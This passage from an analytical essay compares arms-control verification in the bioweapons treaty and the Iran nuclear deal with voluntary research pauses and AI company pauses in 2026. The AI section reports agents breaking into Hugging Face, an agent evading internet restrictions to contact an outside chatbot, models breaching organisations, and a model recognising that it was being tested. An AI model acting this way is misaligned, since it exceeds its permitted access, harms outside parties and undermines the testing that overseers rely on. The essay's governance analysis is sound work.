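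The American objection about secrets also had some basis. In September 2001, journalists revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, and critics thought some of them came close to breaking the convention. Inspectors might have embarrassed a government that believed it was complying. According to Revill and colleagues, other major powers shared the Americans' doubts to some extent, and by 2001 most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" in the talks. The American refusal ended the negotiations, but an agreed protocol would probably have been weak.

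### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The members took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group also covers six other topics and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel saw the speech as a political opening because the United States had long resisted verification, and noted that Russia called the proposal "brilliant".

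Little came of Trump's idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the only detailed American presentation, a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their voluntary reports and to flag worrying research. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. Russia had praised Trump's idea but blocked the agenda of that month's meeting of the treaty's members. AI might help analysts sort through published research and trade data, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a closed military laboratory.

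The working group missed its deadline that month and continued into 2026. By the end of August its members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text of a final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That percentage is a poor measure of how close they are to a deal, because the remaining text covers some of the hardest questions, including when decisions will need consensus, and the agreed passages count only if the members adopt the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned language about "legally-binding" measures.

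The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the convention's review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process might implode. Even if the group agrees on the draft, there would still be no inspectors, because the draft would only set up another working group to discuss possible verification measures.

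Dando and Whitby (2025) expect a stronger biological treaty to eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical treaty. Revill and colleagues recommend a more modest package, with a new study of verification technology, clearer procedures for handling accusations and more staff. Their plan looks easier to achieve. It would not have exposed the Soviet programme quickly, but an agreed procedure for investigating the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak might have shortened the deception by years.

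### Whether states give up only useless weapons

The two treaties differ in more than inspection, so their records alone don't prove that inspection works and trust doesn't. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones, and the chemical treaty came two decades later, when Moscow had begun to accept inspectors. The biological treaty also has not been a complete failure. Several other countries started biological weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to CBW Events, the weapons never became as widespread as many people feared.

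Another explanation is that states give up weapons they consider militarily useless, and treaties merely record the fact. The American decision of 1969 fits this well. The Soviet Union is a counterexample, because it signed the same treaty and expanded its programme. Defenders of the explanation can reply that Soviet leaders thought the weapons were useful and so never gave them up. That reply saves the theory but makes it much less helpful to a negotiator. The two superpowers reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of weapon within about two years of each other, and a negotiator could not tell from a government's signature which conclusion it had reached.

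It isn't even clear that military usefulness drove the Soviet decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom the weapons were meant for or when anyone would have used them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) argues that Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West, used the promise of weapons to win support for genetic engineering. The Soviets may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. Even after Nixon's announcement, a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army told them that a secret American programme continued. Nobody has shown how much this affected Soviet policy, and Soviet spies never located such a programme. But a state may keep a weapon because its scientists want funding or because it misjudges its rival, regardless of how well the weapon would work in a war.

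Chemical weapons also test the explanation, because states gave them up even though armies had found uses for them. Iraq, for example, used them extensively against Iran in the 1980s. For the United States and the Soviet Union, however, their main remaining purpose was to deter or answer a chemical attack by the other. Two states in that position lose very little by disarming together, provided each can see the other doing it. This is an assurance game, and inspectors can provide the assurance. Assad, by contrast, was fighting rebels and civilians who had no chemical weapons, so his remained useful to him after everyone else had destroyed theirs.

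## Iran's nuclear programme: a verified limit that ended for political reasons

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, mostly for ten to fifteen years. In return the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. Inspectors found Iran keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 after a change of president. Iran then abandoned the limits one by one.

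### One year as a target

Iran had already promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to build nuclear weapons. But its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope uranium-235, could produce material for either power stations or bombs. Fuel for power stations usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Since inspectors could not verify Iran's intentions, the negotiators focused on how quickly it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

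Officials called this Iran's breakout time. It didn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself, work that American intelligence thought would take about a year and could go on at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A former American nuclear security official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) that the American negotiators had instructions to secure a one-year breakout time and maintain it for a decade or more.

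| What the deal limited | Before the talks | Under the deal | Limit due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges for enriching uranium | About 19,000, of several types | 5,060, all of the oldest type | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | Up to nearly 20% | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 12,000 kg | 300 kg | January 2031 |

More centrifuges, or better ones, enrich uranium faster. A large stock of enriched uranium also saves time, especially if it is highly enriched, because Iran would already have done part of the work. The negotiators could therefore trade one limit against another, such as by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges. They chose to restrict the number of centrifuges, their quality and the stock, which was too small to yield even one bomb. American officials estimated that together the limits lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to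 about a year.

The one-year breakout time was meant to give other governments time to establish that Iran was going for a bomb, decide what to do, and do it, according to the Center for American Progress' *Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015). Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left the White House. He said a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility".

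Critics thought a year was too short. Three former officials, including a CIA director and a chief inspector, warned in Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* that Washington would spend part of it validating the evidence. Chin and Lincy argued that new sanctions could not change Iran's mind within a year, so the deal depended on the threat of force. They were probably right about sanctions, but a year is long enough to carry out air strikes. In June 2025 Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants in twelve days.

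The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The American government thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant, so the deal needed inspectors who could find one.

### Inspectors and snapback

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carried out the inspections. The deal, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), gave the agency daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz for 15 years, with electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Iran agreed to 130 to 150 designated inspectors. Inspectors would also monitor centrifuge rotor parts for 20 years and all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25. A secret enrichment plant would need both, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain as well as the plant.

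If the agency suspected an undeclared site, it could ask to visit. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on how to settle the matter. If they could not, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the Americans and Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Inspectors also had to protect commercial secrets and could not use visits to interfere with military activities.

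The procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback, kept Iran from being protected by a Security Council veto, as other violators have been. A participant that believed Iran was cheating first took its complaint through a dispute process lasting about 35 days. If that failed, it could notify the Council, which then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the relief from sanctions. Without such a resolution, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing the resolution, and Russia alone could not prevent this.

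If a dispute over an undeclared site took the full 24 days and the sanctions procedure the full 65, the response would take 89 days, or about three months. That is as long as Iran's breakout time before the deal. With a year's breakout time, nine months would remain for the sanctions to take effect or for military action.

Snapback had two weaknesses. Iran had announced that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using the penalty was likely to end the deal. Snapback also penalised only Iran, so if the United States broke its side of the bargain, Iran's main remedy was to break the limits.

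### Compliance and withdrawal

After the limits took effect in January 2016, the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main ones. Twice in 2016 it found Iran slightly over its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors need, and Iran sent the excess abroad.

President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups. None of these objections concerned a violation of the deal. The Obama administration had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so the next president could leave on his own authority. The deal also did not require notice of withdrawal, whereas Japan had to give two years' notice to end the Washington naval treaty.

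Suppose a new government believes that sanctions will produce a better deal or a weaker Iran. It then values the collapse of the agreement (P in the condition for a lasting halt) at 3.5 instead of 1, but still values the existing deal at 3. The right-hand side of the condition becomes 2/1.5, or 1.33. Because δ^d can never exceed 1, neither patience nor faster detection would keep this government in the deal.

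The Iran nuclear deal is unusually clear evidence that verification alone can't sustain a halt. Inspections were working and Iran was complying, but the agreement failed because the next US administration preferred no deal. With the Biological Weapons Convention, it is harder to separate the effects of weak inspection from those of a party that never wanted to comply.

The inspectors never fully resolved questions about nuclear material at several undeclared sites, which they linked mainly to work from the early 2000s. This left room to doubt Iran's honesty about its past, even while it kept to the limits on its current programme.

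### Iran's steps away from the limits

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, hoping that the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. In May 2019 it began to reduce its compliance in steps 60 days apart. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it exceeded the stockpile limit, enriched to a higher level, started using advanced centrifuges, resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow, and then installed more centrifuges than the deal allowed. Because Iran announced each step in advance and inspectors remained in the plants, the early breaches look more like bargaining than a rush to build a bomb.

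Iran's later steps away from the deal were more serious. According to USIP's *Timeline*, Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In February 2021 it also ended the extra monitoring the deal required, leaving only the inspections it owed under its ordinary agreement with the IAEA. By March 2022, American officials thought Iran could make enough material for a bomb in as little as a week.

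President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, but the talks failed. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give. Inspectors could not solve this commitment problem, because it depended on how Americans would vote in future elections.

The two sides also could not simply have restored the old limits. By then Iran had learned to run better centrifuges, and it would keep that knowledge even if it shipped out its uranium and put its machines back in storage. State Department officials conceded that even with full compliance, Iran's breakout time would be less than a year.

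### The strikes of 2025 and the return of sanctions

By June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. American intelligence agencies assessed that year that Iran was not building a weapon.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for not cooperating fully over the undeclared sites. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law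 suspending cooperation with the agency.

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in August 2025. The power to use it was due to expire in October, ten years after the deal was formally adopted. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that they acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its enriched uranium. UN sanctions returned in September, as the procedure's designers intended. But Iran responded by halting the agreement it had just reached with Grossi in Cairo on terms for new inspections. In October it declared the 2015 deal over.

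A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end its sanctions. Until they reached a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was. The memorandum left all the main limits to later negotiation, according to New Lines Magazine's *There Is No Iran Nuclear Deal and There May Never Be* (2026). The memorandum has not ended the fighting. American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

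The inspectors now know much less than they did in 2018. In a report dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not confirm the state of Iran's uranium stocks or rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed sites. The available evidence does not suggest that Iran is rushing to build a bomb. American and Iranian officials have said this year that Iran has not resumed enrichment, and Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that Grossi saw no indication in October that Iran was repairing the damaged plants.

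Each side blames the other for the lack of inspections. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that this reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The Times of Israel reports that Iran will not discuss inspections while Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again (*UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

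Iran may be using the threat of attack as an excuse for restricting inspections, but the danger is real. An inspector who located the 60% enriched uranium would also be locating a target. Saddam Hussein faced the same trade-off between transparency and security. It is much worse for Iran now than it was in 2015, because the inspecting powers have since bombed sites they want to see.

### A delay or a solution

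Critics of the 2015 deal made a strong argument that Iran received permanent relief from sanctions in exchange for temporary limits, and could wait for those limits to expire. The limit on centrifuges would end first, and breakout time would then shrink even while Iran fully complied. President Obama acknowledged in an August 2015 interview, reported by Michigan Public (2015), that breakout time would shrink again after some restrictions ended at 15 years. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington think tank, studied Iran's confidential plan for expanding enrichment and estimated a breakout time of four months by the deal's thirteenth year. Inspectors could have reported this expansion, but the deal would have permitted it.

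Defenders answered that delay was the aim. Samore had said the administration's strategy was "to buy time". Some commitments had no end date, including the promise not to do certain work on weapon designs. The Western governments also expected to gain confidence in Iran's programme over time, though nothing in the deal would have extended the limits if they didn't. Obama's officials argued that no better deal was available. Colin Kahl, a White House adviser, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Better Deal to Find, White House Advisor Claims* that without the deal Iran could cut its breakout time to a month.

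The deal's defenders have the better argument if breakout time is the measure. Critics feared that Iran's breakout time would fall to four months by about 2029, but it was down to about a week by 2022, after the United States had left the deal. The limit on centrifuges would have held until January 2026, and Israel and the United States had bombed the plants by then.

The bombing destroyed an industry that the deal would eventually have made legal, and the damage may delay Iran for years. But destroying it took two wars, and the IAEA can no longer account for uranium that the deal would have barred Iran from making.

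The end dates gave the deal's American opponents one of their main reasons to leave, but they did not cause the unravelling that simple game theory predicts. Iran would probably not have signed without them. The naval powers faced a similar problem in the 1920s and extended their battleship holiday before it ran out. It is impossible to know whether Iran and the other powers could have done the same, because the United States left in the third year.

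## Pauses by scientists and companies without a treaty

Scientists and companies have sometimes stopped work they considered dangerous, though no law or treaty required it. In 1974 biologists put off some genetic engineering experiments for about seven months, until they had agreed on safety rules. AI companies announced several pauses in 2026, but outsiders had few ways to check them, and there is no sign that any pause led a rival to stop.

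### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Other scientists pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 researchers at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study such risks, and Berg led the resulting committee.

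In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues urged caution, but not a pause, with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

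About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the pause with graded containment, which required stronger precautions for riskier experiments, from ordinary laboratory hygiene up to sealed rooms. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend only on careful staff. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

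In June 1976, the NIH turned this scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing them in 1979, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than many had feared, and by the early 1980s the rules exempted most experiments.

Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on public grants, so a researcher who ignored the letter risked losing money and reputation. Researchers also lost little by waiting, because their rivals were waiting too and the meeting already had a date. Breaking the pause in secret would have been hard to benefit from, since academic scientists get credit for a result only by publishing it.

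Military laboratories don't need to publish. The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended, but the Soviet Union was by then expanding its secret biological weapons programme.

Companies soon became a major force in the field. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again, but the public found out only months later. Berg warned in *Nature* in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of self-regulation. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* similarly argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do.

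### The pause on virus research

Influenza researchers tried a voluntary pause in January 2012, after two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers themselves decided to resume.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the American government withheld new funding from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It also asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, though the NIH later let about half of them continue.

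The government could enforce this pause by withholding money, a power that Berg and his colleagues never had. But it could not stop laboratories that used other money, at home or abroad. The pause had no fixed end because it was to last until officials wrote a new policy. They finished in December 2017, by which time the pause had lasted more than five times as long as the recombinant-DNA pause. The new policy required a special review before the government funded such experiments, but reviewers examined only a handful of projects. Whether the government should fund these experiments remained unsettled, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause.

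### The letter of March 2023

More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the 2023 letter on AI, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

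No major company paused, and no government required one to. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so OpenAI might have given up little by agreeing to pause.

Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause in work that they and their peers were doing. Most signers of the 2023 letter did not run the companies that would have had to stop, and no common funder could pressure those companies. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but did not specify what result would allow training to resume.

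### What the AI companies stopped in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had given itself a similar exemption in 2025. Its rules allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Both policies therefore require less restraint when competitors are close.

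Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year.

| Company and period | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the large run | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the exercises | Other training and product releases |
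| OpenAI, from September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | No end date announced | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its model Astra on 3 September. Rodriguez reports that safety testers had told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve security, but the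 company did not have to satisfy the testers before releasing Astra.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent evaded internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the wider pause in training that followed. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had further safeguards, which left the decision to the company.

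Anthropic also had incidents, in which its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. It continued to release products, including a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

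Ten days before that release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He announced the company's most deliberate pause on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

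*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make it harder to steal its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and reported fixing more than 18,000 security flaws. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all.

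According to Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks of work at that speed would achieve about as much as twelve at the earlier speed, so the delay was a larger concession than it would have been in 2025.

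Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the company had already disclosed the delay in October.

### Who could check

Nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay directly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. But the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing. Even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in the filing could bring legal trouble.

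The same problem affects Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts as safety. Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone outside the company checks what happens during those 14 days.

METR's review shows that outsiders can examine a company from the inside, although Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from the published report. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. This is a commercial version of the trade-off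 between transparency and security. Evaluators with enough access could at least confirm whether a training run had started.

OpenAI's pauses were no easier to check. The research groups METR and Redwood published reports on the Hugging Face attack, but reporting on an attack is different from monitoring whether training had stopped. Rivals could see OpenAI's product releases but not which training runs it had suspended.

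A rival may also doubt the motive behind a pause. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), said that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, which contained none of the strong measures in Amodei's essay. The bill would have allowed the government to block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. This criticism gives competitors a reason to suspect that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, though it doesn't show that the delay was insincere.

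### What happens if nobody follows

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized unilateral pauses in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about AI should stop building it, their employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not others do the same. As he defines it, SURA has no plan for what to do if the race continues.

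Alexander does want a mutual pause. His earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten) mocks opponents who treat every proposal for a joint pause as unilateral. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned about making AI safe. His objection to SURA applies when neither pause happens. If a careful company then stops alone, less careful ones lead the race, and the careful company has given up its chance to make the first very powerful system safe.

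His fallback, which he calls Plan C, is for the careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, then use their lead to work on safety and release the system just before rivals catch up. It is meant for a world in which nobody follows, but the lead must be long enough for the safety work. Alexander has given a really good version a more than 90% chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it wild to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Nobody can test either judgement in advance, but the lead is a weak point because American companies are usually only a few months apart, according to Amodei.

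Vitalik Buterin (2026), the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, raises a different objection to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that in practice the plan amounts to racing in the belief that one's own side is good. If every company thinks it is the careful one, each has a reason to accelerate.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a version of the unilateral pause with a fallback. A leading company would stop its frontier training runs and move the staff to safety work and products. If the others did not pause as a result, it would resume. The company would define the pause to suit its own work, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and adapt it later as others joined.

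A company that is willing to resume racing can justify a pause with a much lower chance of being followed. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a company that races against a racing rival for ten periods gets 10. If it stops for one period, sees that the rival has not followed and resumes, it gets 9. If the rival joins after the first period and both hold back for the other nine, it gets 27. A conditional pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of being followed is above about 6%. A company that would never resume gets nothing if the rival doesn't follow, so it needs a chance of at least 37%.

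The fallback, a threat to resume, also gives the rival a reason to stop. Against a company that will never resume, the rival gets 50 by racing throughout and only 32 by joining after one period. Against Irving's company, it gets 14 by racing and still gets 32 by joining.

These figures assume that the company loses nothing permanently by pausing. If it instead loses customers and staff in a failed pause, and earns only half as much afterwards, the chance that others follow has to exceed 24%. Some also object that an early pause uses up a lead the company may need later, when its models are more dangerous. That would raise the required chance too.

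Irving acknowledges that the company must act on ambiguous evidence about whether others have also paused. A rival could announce a six-week delay of its own, and nobody outside could confirm it. The company might then resume even though the rival had stopped, or keep waiting while the rival trained in secret. Without inspection, a short conditional pause is safer than a long one.

Zvi Mowshowitz defends stopping on moral grounds as well. He rejects the argument that a company may build something that could kill everyone because someone else would build it anyway. His objection applies even if no one else stops, but it doesn't reduce the danger from those who continue. He also makes the practical argument that people who resign and explain why make the public and politicians more likely to support a joint pause.

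Mowshowitz concedes that a global pause probably won't happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that it would hurt Plan C if every careful company and researcher stopped. But he thinks a moderate amount of stopping probably helps even Plan C, though he is unsure. A few resignations could alert governments while leaving most safety researchers in place. That seems plausible for individuals, but less so for a company, which can't stop its largest training run a little at a time without falling behind its competitors.

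The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would apply a conditional pause to the whole United States. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants development to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that Washington is serious about a deal. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Here again, the harm from being ignored depends on how quickly Washington recognises that talks have failed, which governments tend to be slow to admit.

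The evidence so far suggests that companies copy a rival's commitments more readily when those commitments require little sacrifice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but it did not announce a matching delay on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead published a statement that day calling for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the statement specified no consequences for companies that broke the rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined, according to a transcript in Shapira, in *Special Report*.

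An older example is less encouraging. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before Claude came out.

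## Military AI: the talks on autonomous weapons and between Washington and Beijing

A company can delay its own training run, but governments decide how armies use AI. Talks in Geneva on weapons that choose their own targets began in 2014, and Washington and Beijing have exchanged several promises about AI since 2024. Neither set of talks has yet stopped anyone from building military AI systems.

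### What Geneva has discussed since 2014

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons systems, which critics call killer robots. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets using its sensors and a stored description of what to hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot approves every strike is not autonomous in this sense.

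Governments held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. They set up a group of governmental experts in 2016 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that the existing law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chairman (UN, 2026).

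Most proposals sort autonomous weapons into two tiers. States would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully because nobody can predict or control what they will hit. They would allow the rest within limits, for example on the types of target and on where and how long a weapon may operate. A drone that hunts for people across a city for days would probably be banned, while a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would be allowed within limits.

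Supporters disagree about which systems to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban unpredictable systems and any that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). At a consultation in early 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer contained previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that follows the talks, reports that one delegation wanted to prohibit every system that does not allow meaningful human control.

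### What the main powers want

The United States argues that the existing law of war is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the military to decide what is appropriate. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

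Russia also says existing law is enough and a new treaty would be premature. Israel, another large arms producer, opposes binding rules too. Ukraine supported a new protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, even though it has more reason than most countries to want every weapon it can get.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, meaning lethal weapons that, among other features, operate without human control throughout their mission and cannot be switched off once launched. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China would give up little under such a ban.

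Votes in the UN General Assembly show that most other states want new rules. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the 2025 counts, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the 2026 count.

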